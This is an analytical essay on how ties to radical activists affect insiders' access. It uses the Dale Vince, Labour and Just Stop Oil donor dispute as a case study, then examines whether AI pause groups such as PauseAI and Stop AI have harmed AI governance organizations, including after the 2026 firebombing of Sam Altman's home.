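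The funder was Dale Vince, founder of the green electricity company Ecotricity, which had given money to Labour since 2013. Vince also funded Just Stop Oil from its start in early 2022. The group wanted to stop new oil and gas projects in the North Sea, and its members glued themselves to roads, walked slowly in front of traffic and interrupted sports matches.

### From a shared donor to "eco-zealots"

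In January 2023 Sky News and Tortoise Media reported that Vince had given £360,000 to Labour since the 2019 election and another £20,000 to Starmer. Forrest reported in *Keir Starmer accepted thousands from Just Stop Oil and XR donor* that Vince said he had probably given Just Stop Oil "tens of thousands". The Conservatives promptly demanded that Labour return the £360,000, Cutler (2023) reported in *Keir Starmer handed HUNDREDS OF THOUSANDS in donations from eco-zealot*.

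On 1 February the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told Parliament that the trade unions and Just Stop Oil "bankroll" Starmer and his party, according to the House of Commons' *Engagements* (2023). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found no evidence that Just Stop Oil, or the American fund that provided most of its money, had ever donated to Labour. It asked Sunak to correct the record, but he did not reply.

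The Conservatives returned to the subject in late May. Their chairman, Greg Hands, wrote to Labour asking it to return Vince's donations, by then about £1.5 million. The home secretary, Suella Braverman, said Starmer was "in bed" with Just Stop Oil's donors. In early June Sunak accused "eco zealots" at the group of "writing Keir Starmer's energy policy", as reported in the BBC's *I’ve never lobbied Labour over Just Stop Oil, says donor*.

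The story also became less accurate as people repeated it. On 1 June a Sky News presenter told a Labour politician that his party had taken £1.5 million from Just Stop Oil, although an on-screen banner correctly said the money came from one of the group's backers. Hands called Vince the group's founder, which both Vince and the group denied, according to Full Fact's *Labour has received around £1.5 million from a Just Stop Oil donor*. Vince had funded both organizations, but many people heard that one had funded the other. An insider who shares a funder with a radical group should expect her opponents to exaggerate the connection.

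### How Labour responded

Labour condemned Just Stop Oil but defended taking money from Dale Vince. Starmer called the protesters "wrong" and "arrogant", and told a radio caller that Vince's donations would not make "a blind bit of difference" to his tough line on them. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a senior Labour politician, said Vince was a "perfectly legitimate person to take money from" and could give to other causes if he wished, according to The Independent's *Labour donor Dale Vince vows to double money*.

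Labour also kept its pledge to issue no new licences for North Sea oil and gas while honouring existing ones. Vince pointed out that Starmer had announced this at Davos, so the policy was not a response to the latest donations. Labour delayed a separate plan to spend £28 billion a year on green investment, which Vince called "very sensible" given the economy, according to City AM's *Labour and Just Stop Oil donor says there's "no kind of deal"*. The Conservatives' attacks might have made it easier for Labour to put off the spending, but the state of the public finances is enough to explain the delay.

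Labour could have afforded to return Vince's money. It accepted £2.2 million from the businessman Gary Lubner on 30 May, two days after Hands sent his letter, and had accepted £3 million from Lord Sainsbury in April, according to The Irish News. But a refund would have looked like an admission that the Conservatives were right. In the gatekeeper model described earlier, an official can avoid embarrassment by refusing contact. By June Labour had already been embarrassed, so it had less to gain from dropping Vince than before anyone knew about him.

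Labour could keep a donation without giving the donor access, and there is less evidence about access. On 31 May Vince said he had spoken to Starmer by phone the previous week, for the second time, according to City AM's *Labour*. So Starmer was still willing to talk to him four months after the first reports, though the call came just before the worst of the attacks. Vince said they had not discussed Just Stop Oil. In July he said he had told Labour he wanted nothing from it, and that Labour had made clear "there is nothing on offer".

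### What Vince did with his money

Vince first responded on 31 May by offering to double whatever the public gave Just Stop Oil over the next 48 hours (24 hours, according to Full Fact). He called the offer his answer to "right-wing mud slinging". In *I helped fund Just Stop Oil, but no more*, Vince (2023) said he had given the group more than £340,000 by October. In January he had guessed that the total was "tens of thousands". If both figures are about right, most of his money reached the group while the Conservatives were attacking Labour over it.

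He stopped funding Just Stop Oil on 6 October 2023. In *The launch of Dale’s new campaign* (2023), he wrote that the government would drill "come what may" and would welcome more protest because it fed a culture war. He concluded that further disruption would be pointless and even counterproductive. He said he would put his time and money into Just Vote, a campaign that encouraged young people and voters who cared about the environment to elect a greener government.

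Vince told the BBC that Labour had not influenced him and that stopping was "completely my own decision" (BBC's *Dale Vince*). He would have had reason to say this even if someone in the party had asked him to stop, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The attacks seem to have influenced him indirectly, since he complained that the Conservatives had "weaponised" the group's tactics. He gave other reasons too, including the government's decision to grant many new drilling licences that summer.

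His donations to Labour then grew much larger.

| Period or date | Ecotricity's donations to Labour and its politicians |
|---|---|
| 2013 to June 2023 | Just under £1.5 million in total |
| 23 November 2023 | £1 million |
| 20 February 2024 | £1 million |
| March 2024 | £500,000 |
| Quarter covering the 2024 election campaign | £2.1 million |

The March figure comes from *Green energy tycoon takes Labour election donations to more than £5m*, and the last one from Electoral Commission data reported by The Independent. Vince gave £1 million of the £2.1 million the day after Sunak called the election, and that donation took his lifetime total past £5 million, according to the New Statesman (2024). After the Conservatives demanded that Labour return about £1.5 million, Labour accepted another £4.6 million, roughly three times as much.

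Labour accepted all these later donations after Vince had stopped funding Just Stop Oil, so they don't show that it would have taken such sums from someone still paying for road blockades. By then he was also less useful to the Conservatives for attacking Labour. In February 2024 he said he had gone from an "eco yob" to a "mega donor" (Vince (2024), in *Labour donors will max out £35m limit for general election funds*).

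### Whether the attacks moved voters

The Conservatives had chosen an unpopular group to attack. In July, YouGov (2023) asked 3,700 British adults about Just Stop Oil, and 64% had an unfavourable opinion of it while 17% had a favourable one. But voters could dislike the group without blaming Labour for its donor.

Labour's lead over the Conservatives changed little at the height of the row. It was 19 points on 30–31 May and 16 points on 6–7 June, according to YouGov's *Voting Intention* (2023). That 3-point fall could easily be due to chance, and the lead was back to 19 points in the next poll. It reached 25 points on 20–21 June.

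These polls cannot measure how many votes Labour lost because of the attacks. Boris Johnson, the former Conservative prime minister, announced on 9 June that he was leaving Parliament, after an inquiry into whether he had misled it. That scandal could have hidden a small drop in Labour's support. A randomized experiment would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published one. Labour won the 2024 election by a landslide, but it might have done so regardless of the Vince story.

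### Protest law

Labour's hard line on disruptive protest began before the row. In 2022 Starmer backed the government's plans for tough sentences for protesters who blocked roads, according to AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce summarizing a report in The Times. By October 2023 the BBC described him as increasingly critical of Just Stop Oil. The attacks may have contributed, but the group had spent the summer disrupting popular sports events, which gave him a separate reason to condemn it.

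In June 2023, days after Sunak's "eco zealots" remark, a Green member of the House of Lords tried to block new rules that let the police restrict protests causing "more than a minor" hindrance. Vince supported her. She needed Labour's votes, but Labour proposed only a "motion of regret", which expressed disapproval but left the rules in place. Labour's Emily Thornberry said that only the elected House of Commons should vote down laws. Labour had this constitutional reason for its choice, and nobody has shown that it would have voted to block the rules without the attacks, though the timing suggests they may have played a part. The episode counts against the idea that Vince's money controlled the party.

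After three years of further protests and a change of government, the law was even stricter. Mortimer (2026), in *Where Are the Climate Protests?*, reports that the human rights organization Liberty blames a series of laws under successive governments, including a new measure against "cumulative disruption", for silencing climate campaigners. The Big Issue recalled that in 2024 courts sentenced five Just Stop Oil members to up to five years in prison over a video call about planned disruption. A dispute over one donor is unlikely to have caused either development.

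### Moderate climate groups

The adviser at the environmental charity would want to know whether Labour also became wary of groups like hers, which had neither funded nor joined Just Stop Oil. Labour did not stop working with environmentalists. In January 2023, while newspapers were reporting Vince's donations, Ed Miliband, the party's climate spokesman, spoke at the launch of the Labour Climate and Environment Forum and promised Labour's strongest manifesto yet on climate change. Support for Friends of the Earth had also risen slightly around the time of Just Stop Oil's motorway protests, so Labour had no obvious electoral reason to avoid it.

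However, one launch event is weak evidence, and Labour was unlikely to shut out a forum with Labour in its name before other organizations. Opposition parties in Britain don't publish lists of their meetings, so researchers can't easily tell whether charities met Labour's politicians less often after the attacks began. Ministers publish such lists, but Labour's cover only the period after July 2024. An increase in meetings then might only show that charities wanted to meet the new government.

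Rupert Read joined the former Green MP Caroline Lucas in calling for a "moderate flank" that did not feel as if it was only for activists, according to Prospect. Read had helped launch Extinction Rebellion, a disruptive climate group older than Just Stop Oil, but he had doubted the radicals' tactics since about 2020, so the attacks on Labour did not prompt his view.

### The aftermath in government

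Labour won in 2024 on a promise to issue no new oil and gas licences. Starmer announced on 22 June 2026 that he would step down, and Andy Burnham replaced him (Shone, 2026, *Labour’s biggest donors backed Burnham for PM, disclosures reveal*). Burnham had himself received £20,000 from Ecotricity in his earlier years as an MP.

Burnham's government cleared the way for production at Jackdaw, a North Sea gas field, on 21 October 2026. He said the gas would protect jobs and help heat homes while the Iran war was pushing up energy prices, according to *UK government approves drilling in controversial Jackdaw gas field* (Muser Press, 2026). Greenpeace blamed "the toxic grip fossil fuel lobbyists still hold over our energy policy". This was almost the reverse of Sunak's accusation three years earlier.

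The approval did not strictly break Labour's promise, because Jackdaw already had a licence, as EconoTimes' *UK Approves Jackdaw Gas Output, Leaves Rosebank Consent Unresolved* (2026) explains. The government had yet to decide on Rosebank, a larger and more contentious field that contains mainly oil. Energy prices, pressure from President Trump and divisions within Labour explain the approval much better than anything the Conservatives said about Vince in 2023.

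In July 2026 Vince publicly urged Labour's next leader to drop the phrase "net zero", abolish the energy department and replace "eco zealotry" with "eco pragmatism" (Vince (2026), in *It's the green economy, stupid*). He had given the party more than £5 million but still had to ask for these changes in public, which suggests that he had not been writing its energy policy.

Moderate groups also criticized Labour in public. In November Mike Davis, head of the environmental think tank Green Alliance, warned that Burnham risked alienating potential Labour voters if his decisions did not match his positive words on climate (Davis, 2026, in *Pragmatic or performative?*). It is too early to know whether the warning will affect Green Alliance's access.

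### Why Vince was hard to drop

The attacks forced Labour to spend weeks answering questions about Vince, and each answer gave the party another chance to condemn Just Stop Oil. The group was already getting little from Labour. It lost Vince as a donor, though he had never been its main one, and afterwards called Labour's politicians "moral cowards". The attacks did not make Labour return Vince's money, refuse more of it or abandon its pledge on new licences.

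Most insiders could not count on the same loyalty. Vince offered Labour millions of pounds before an election, and few others could have replaced him. He may also have had more leeway than an ordinary party member. According to Byline Times' *Labour Member Dale Vince’s Ecotricity Donated Thousands to the Green Party* (2024), his company gave £3,000 to a local branch of the Green Party in 2023, although Labour's rules bar members from supporting its rivals. The gift became public only after the election, so it does not show that Labour knowingly let him break the rules.

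Labour also could not have dropped Vince quietly, as an official could drop the adviser, because the Conservatives were waiting to publicize any refund.

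## Whether pause activists have hurt AI governance organizations

Dale Vince could give Labour millions of pounds, but most AI governance organizations, the research, policy and advocacy bodies that try to shape the rules for advanced AI, have nothing comparable to offer. A think tank that briefs Senate staff on AI usually has no campaign money and few members, and another think tank could give much the same briefing. Its staff therefore have reason to share the climate adviser's fear. The radicals in their case are pause activists, who campaign publicly for a halt to developing more powerful AI.

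### The activist groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group's name was inspired by a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause. The institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organization.

Two former PauseAI activists set up Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out because they wanted to break the law. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. The newsletter also covers ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture. ControlAI flew a blimp over Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and later persuaded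 British members of Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

| Group | What it wants | Main tactics | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems | Legal protests, petitions, lobbying | Violence and any lawbreaking |
| PauseAI US | A treaty halting the most advanced AI development | Meetings between voters and Congress, legal protests | Violence, lawbreaking and work with AI companies |
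| Stop AI | An end to advanced AI development | Blockades, hunger strikes | Violence |
| ControlAI | Political recognition of the extinction risk | Briefings for politicians, advertising, paid work with video creators | Demonstrations |

ControlAI therefore works largely as an insider, although its message is as alarming as the protesters'. It also reaches the public through other people's channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026.

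Some activist groups are openly hostile to the governance organizations. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, and insulted the speaker and the audience. ControlAI spends over 500 words of its published plan criticizing Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving. Officials who knew this would find it hard to believe that the activists and the think tanks were working together, but few would know it.

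### Leicht's argument and the replies

Anton Leicht, who researches and writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that a popular movement would damage the access and credibility of experts who already advise governments. He also feared that a movement would keep making outdated demands or drift towards other causes.

**Few people can tell the groups apart.** Only a small expert audience knows the arguments about AI safety and who makes them, so protests will shape what everyone else thinks "AI safety" is. Leicht accepts the research suggesting that radicals can help moderates, but he thinks this works only when the two groups look clearly distinct.

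Elmore had answered this premise in 2023. She had worked in animal welfare, where she seldom heard anyone worry that radicals would harm other groups' work. The Good Food Institute could celebrate the meat company Tyson's investment in a clean meat startup while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. She thought AI campaigners would face less guilt by association as more people formed their own views of the risk. In 2026 she told Goldman that people would find it "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush".

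The disagreement is partly about timing. Suppose that after a blockade, officials who can tell a think tank from the activists rate it 2 points higher because it looks reasonable by comparison, while the rest rate it 1 point lower. If 30% of officials can tell them apart, the average rating changes by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points. If more than a third can, the average rises. Leicht may therefore be right about the effect in 2025, and Elmore about the effect in later years.

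Some evidence supports Leicht here. PauseAI and Stop AI have confusingly similar names, and even Transformer had to amend its guide to clarify that not all the groups oppose all AI.

Protest movements attract exaggeration and uncomfortable allies, and Leicht expects opponents to blame everyone who works on AI safety for each misstep.

After the firebombing, PauseAI argued in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that without organized, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. If so, discouraging such a movement would not prevent missteps and might make the worst ones more likely. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many people these groups calm and how many they alarm.

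Social Change Lab, the research organization that studied Just Stop Oil, disputes how much harm missteps do. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it argued that resistance to AI was still scattered and local, and that research on other movements could help build a broader one. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, one of its researchers, gave the example of Insulate Britain, an unpopular group that blocked major roads. By Social Change Lab's account, the group drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then made progress on policy. Rogers conceded that a radical flank could also do harm, and that violence in particular could "bring the whole movement down".

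**Shared funders make the link credible.** A think tank can truthfully say it had no part in a protest, but the denial is less convincing if the same donor funds both. Leicht also warned that officials would dismiss real public concern as astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous.

PauseAI responds that most people already want a pause. Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that his group's job was to turn that support into action. But an official can believe the polls and still discount fifty phone calls because a funded group asked people to make them.

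Pause activists and AI governance organizations are linked through funding, but often only indirectly. The Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI, while Coefficient Giving funds many of the think tanks, so an opponent would often have to connect two different donors. The field is small enough to make that easy. Transformer, for example, discloses that both donors support it or its publisher.

As evidence that officials already react to such links, Leicht wrote that senior Trump administration officials were watching how money flowed through AI safety and "readily dismissing" much of the input they could trace to its major funders. He named no official or organization. If he is right, some organizations had already lost credibility by September 2025 because of their donors, not protesters.

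Leicht's other example counts slightly against him. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, which PauseAI had campaigned against. Leicht thought PauseAI's involvement did no harm only because the campaign led by Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, was so much larger. He may be right, but that would still mean a group like PauseAI can join a winning campaign without discrediting it.

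### The lockdown and the firebombing

Two incidents soon tested Leicht's predictions. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told the police that a cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to "murder people" at the company's offices. Stop AI said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies about him. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began, but Transformer noted that PauseAI had organized a protest with the same man the year before.

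Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, and federal officials alleged that he was carrying a document about killing Altman and about humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. The man's lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis.

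The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, though its moderators had warned him about one. It also said he had never held a role in the group or attended any of its events. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him yes, and that he then stopped posting.

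Opponents reacted much as Leicht had predicted. Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, including many researchers who have never joined a protest.

*Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) recounts that Krishnan also linked the attack to a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does research and policy work. Krishnan was blaming an argument, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have been open to that charge even if PauseAI had never existed. A think tank that wrote about human extinction could face the same charge even if it cut every tie to protesters.

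Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He said "doomers" have a very dark view of humanity, but he also mocked the opposite extreme, people who promise everyone a beach house (Angelo, 2026).

Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, publicly objected to lumping all critics together. He softened his criticism of Lehane after reading the full interview. So at least one person inside the company was willing to distinguish critics from attackers.

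The attack took up people's time. Elmore, who had been flying to Washington to finish preparing for a demonstration and meetings with Congress, told Goldman that she kept having to stop to comment on the firebombing. A director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, had to answer a reporter's questions about radicalization. But neither Krishnan nor Lehane announced that he would stop meeting anyone, and there seem to be no reports of a governance organization losing a meeting with the White House or OpenAI because of the attack.

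Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make moderates more credible. He thought the movement was gaining leverage while people condemned its fringe. He was predicting from history within days of the attack and had no data on what officials were doing.

### Whether Congress still met PauseAI US

The rally and the meetings went ahead on 13 and 14 April, three and four days after the attack. De Simone writes in *A future worth fighting for* that close to 100 people joined the rally outside the Capitol, and that dozens of people from 18 states met with congressional offices to ask for a treaty.

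*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a participant who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but attended in a personal capacity, reports that De Simone had scheduled meetings for at least sixty people. The participant joined meetings with the offices of Representatives Robert Menendez, Donald Norcross and Veronica Escobar and of Senator Andy Kim. Norcross's office had asked to move its meeting earlier, and two staffers came. Escobar had planned to attend her meeting but could only drop in to say hello because of a vote.

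The staffers asked when dangerous AI might arrive and whether PauseAI dealt with the AI companies. The account includes no question about the firebombing. The participant had worked on the book that Krishnan had blamed two days earlier, and De Simone was keen to bring someone with that background into Escobar's office.

So a White House adviser's criticism did not close these offices to the movement. But four meetings are weak evidence of how common cancellations were. If each office independently had a one-in-five chance of cancelling because of the attack, all four meetings would still have gone ahead 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the chance had been one in two, all four would have gone ahead only 6% of the time. Some of the scheduled meetings were cancelled, according to the account, but it gives no details of who cancelled or why.

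Junior staff also meet with many people, especially voters from their own district. Kalla and Broockman's experiment showed that constituents can often get a meeting, but seldom with anyone senior. An hour with a committee's chief counsel is harder to get, and a think tank that wants one cannot appeal to an office's duty to its voters. Moreover, all the lawmakers the participant lobbied were Democrats, who had little reason to follow a Republican White House.

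Staffers' remarks to activists in person are a little more informative. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, told the volunteers about a famously rude staffer who greeted him by asking if he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that America should negotiate with China rather than pause alone, and the staffer reportedly became curious. The staffer had contempt for the policy but still talked with Leahy.

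According to PauseAI, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group's conference in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support before she could act. That is nearly the opposite of what Leicht would predict. PauseAI has an obvious interest in repeating her remark, but it fits the idea that public pressure can make an insider's advice more useful by giving politicians more reason to act on it.

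### Attacks that came before the protests

If activists had caused the governance organizations' troubles, those troubles should have been milder before the protests grew. In October 2023, when PauseAI was five months old and Stop AI did not yet exist, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

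Politico's case against the fellows depended entirely on association. Open Philanthropy had ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and to effective altruism, which the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried had made famous. A former congressman compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby secretly funding foreign policy staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write a White House document on AI rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

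These critics attacked the network for being too close to the industry. In 2026, Krishnan attacked "doomers" for stirring up hatred of the industry. An organization that cut every link to protesters to avoid Krishnan's charge would still face the critics' charge, and might look even closer to the industry. OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode concerned Encode's possible ties to Elon Musk and alleged no blockade, so they did not depend on protesters either.

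The story is useful for another reason, because Politico asked the gatekeepers about it.

| Office | Reply about its Horizon fellow |
|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | Said the office benefits from fellows, who work under supervision |
| Senator Todd Young | Said the fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow worked on AI licensing |
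| House Science Committee | Said the fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Said it had long benefited from fellows, and had since hired this one full-time |
| Senator Mike Rounds | Did not respond |

None of the offices said it would drop its fellow. The Commerce Committee had hired its fellow before the story appeared, so the hire shows that the fellow was useful but doesn't show that the publicity was harmless. Young's office played down its fellow's role, which suggests some embarrassment. An office can respond to bad publicity by keeping the help and talking about it less.

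### Other causes of lost access

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI governance organizations' meetings, testimony, appointments or contracts before and after the protests or the firebombing. Detecting a modest loss of access would take a lot of data. If a think tank normally has 30 meetings a quarter with congressional staff, chance alone could easily make two successive quarters differ by 15, so a 10% drop, or three meetings, would be too small to distinguish from chance. Across twenty such think tanks, a 10% drop would be 60 meetings out of 600, but chance could still produce a difference of about 68.

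A larger fall in access or credibility would be easier to see but hard to attribute to activists. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, a month before police arrested the Stop AI protesters at OpenAI's doors. Organizations that had helped Biden's officials lost much of their audience that January, regardless of what activists did. Party ties could also explain such a fall, since Republican officials had reason to distrust experts who had worked for Biden.

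Industry money has changed the electoral risks politicians face. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who don't. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given it $50 million, according to Wright. A member of Congress who stops returning a think tank's calls may be worried about these funds rather than about pause activists.

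Lobbyists were also turning from the White House to Congress in March 2026, because lawmakers would now decide what happened to the administration's AI plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). A governance organization that did the same would have had fewer White House meetings that April even if nobody had attacked Altman.

Other events could have hidden any harm the firebombing did to governance organizations. In the same month, Anthropic was holding back the general release of Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials who had ignored AI safety experts in March might well have wanted their advice in April. If a think tank's meetings rose by ten because of Mythos and fell by four because of the firebombing, its records would show a gain of six.

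Leicht's first two premises look largely right for 2025 and early 2026, because officials and journalists blurred the groups together and opponents exploited an attack within days. Evidence from as early as 2023 supports his third premise, about shared funders. But there is very little evidence that governance organizations lost access because of pause activists rather than their own donors, ideas and party ties. A modest loss of access is still quite possible, especially in the White House, where an insider would be least likely to disclose it.

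### Whether "pause" still marks a speaker as radical

In 2023, asking for a pause set activists apart from most of Washington. By September 2026, the heads of major AI companies were asking for one too, according to *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) by Fight for the Future, a digital rights group. The executives' warnings sounded much like those of the doomers Lehane had complained about five months earlier. Fight for the Future told Congress to believe the warnings but not to let the executives write the rules.

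Politicians were also calling for AI regulation. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the left-wing senator and the right-wing strategist both thought Washington was too slow to restrain AI. In the same week, Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, led a bipartisan push in the House for urgent regulation, according to *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (Common Dreams, 2026). *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards. AI then became an issue in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress.

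Much of this support, however, was for regulation, a milder demand than a pause. According to a critic's summary in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht had by then argued that a pause would appeal only to the radical wings of both parties, not centrists. Sanders and Bannon fit that description rather well. Beyer's push shows that worry about AI had spread beyond those wings, but it doesn't show that centrists wanted development to stop.

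The White House still rejected sweeping rules in late September, and technology executives visiting Washington were more likely to be "fêted than reprimanded", according to *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* (Gold, 2026). Executives could evidently ask for a pause and keep their access. But the government wants their technology and investment, and it may have taken their warnings as a sign of how powerful their products were, so a small think tank that asked for a pause could not count on the same welcome.

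The word "pause" also covers different proposals. PauseAI US wants an international treaty and refuses to work with the AI companies, while an executive may mean a slowdown that his rivals join and his own company helps design. A congressional staffer who might have assumed in 2023 that anyone calling for a pause was a crank would have to ask in December 2026 which kind of pause the speaker meant.

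Pause activists and governance organizations probably now differ more in their tactics than in their demands. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a radical group's tactics changed how people saw a peaceful group alongside it, but its demands made no significant difference. If officials react similarly, another firebombing would be a greater risk to a governance organization than sharing a slogan with PauseAI, particularly if the suspect had held a job, a grant or a volunteer role in the field.

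## How AI governance organizations manage links to pause activists

An AI governance organization can decide whom to fund, hire, march with and condemn, though it cannot prevent violence by strangers. Few organizations publish rules about these decisions. None of the larger AI policy institutes seems to have said whether its staff may join a protest or sign a call for a pause. The activist groups have published much more because they face the same problem. A think tank has reason to fear that officials will confuse it with PauseAI, and PauseAI has just as much reason to fear being confused with Stop AI.

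### Conduct rules and expulsion

PauseAI tries to control what people do in its name. Its published code of conduct requires protesters to obey the law, avoid verbal and physical aggression, and do nothing that might damage the movement's reputation. PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, and da Rui write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that national groups use the name under a licence the central organization can revoke. They also promise that PauseAI will publicly break with anyone who advocates violence.

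PauseAI US described its rules in a statement in November 2025, after threats led OpenAI to lock down its offices. The statement appears in a forum post that reproduces WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers check protest signs and reject any that might suggest violence, for instance by showing blood. One volunteer has the job of making sure nobody blocks the sidewalk.

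Such rules work best on people who have a role in the group. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who worry about AI is prepared to use violence. An open forum with 20,000 such members would have about an 18% chance of including at least one, while a team of 200 volunteers would have about a 0.2% chance, even without vetting. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had joined PauseAI's forum but never became a volunteer.

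Expelling people is riskier. After Holly Elmore removed the future founders of Stop AI, they set up a group where she had no say over what they did. Stop AI expelled one of them in November 2025, saying that he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence. When OpenAI warned its staff about him that week, it still described him as being "from StopAI", although he had posted hours earlier that he had left.

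The earlier expulsion was more useful to PauseAI US, which could truthfully deny working with Stop AI. The group also volunteered that it had organized a protest with the same man in 2024. A reporter could easily have found that out, and leaving it out would have looked worse.

There is little sign that gatekeepers know about these rules. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is by a participant who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wants to halt advanced AI. Even this participant was surprised by how reasonable PauseAI US's strategy was, including its commitment to nonviolence. If people that close to the group get a different impression from the internet, a busy Senate aide probably does too.

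### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

By early September 2026, PauseAI had withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders, citing their harsh criticism. It did not suggest that anyone had broken the law. PauseAI said it supported pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character. Elmore had written that it was wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and had called for Nuremberg-style trials of AI developers.

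Commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a LessWrong forum discussion, disagreed about whether this was a good reason. One argued that safety researchers at AI companies could write papers for PauseAI to show politicians, but would have no reason to help people who planned to put them on trial. Another replied that a criminal trial is the lawful alternative to violence, and that most people would expect one for someone who had knowingly endangered everyone. Several thought it absurd to criticize actions but never character, since people judge character by actions.

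PauseAI may find it hard to make outsiders notice the break. Its website had listed Elmore under "National Chapters" (PauseAI), and the two groups had almost the same name. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that he would probably change the name if he were PauseAI. Before the break, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had warned PauseAI that the public would not see the two groups as separate.

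### Disavowals

An organization can issue a disavowal quickly and lose almost nothing by it. The Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, was the first of these four organizations to respond to the attack on Altman's home. Its chief executive issued a statement the same day (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). PauseAI had responded by 12 April, when The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quoted its statement. The Washington Post interviewed a director of Kairos on 13 April, for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried. Stop AI published a post the next day, which Goldman quotes.

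| Organization | Date | What it said about the violence | What it said about its own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 10 April | "Despicable and utterly indefensible" | Nothing about PauseAI or its funding |
| PauseAI | By 12 April | Condemned all "violence, intimidation and harassment" | Listed the suspect's contacts with the group |
| Kairos | 13 April | "Horrifying", and wrong whatever the cause | Rejected blame, but called for continuing work against radicalization |
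| Stop AI | 14 April | Said it was "deeply committed to nonviolence" | Described the suspect's question on its forum and said it had removed both founders in 2025 |

The institute could respond within hours because it had no contact with the suspect to explain. PauseAI had more to explain. After it banned him, a moderator began deleting his messages, the group's usual practice with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might want them. If the moderator had finished, a routine step to cut ties would have looked like destroying evidence. PauseAI disclosed the deletions itself and invited journalists and investigators to contact it.

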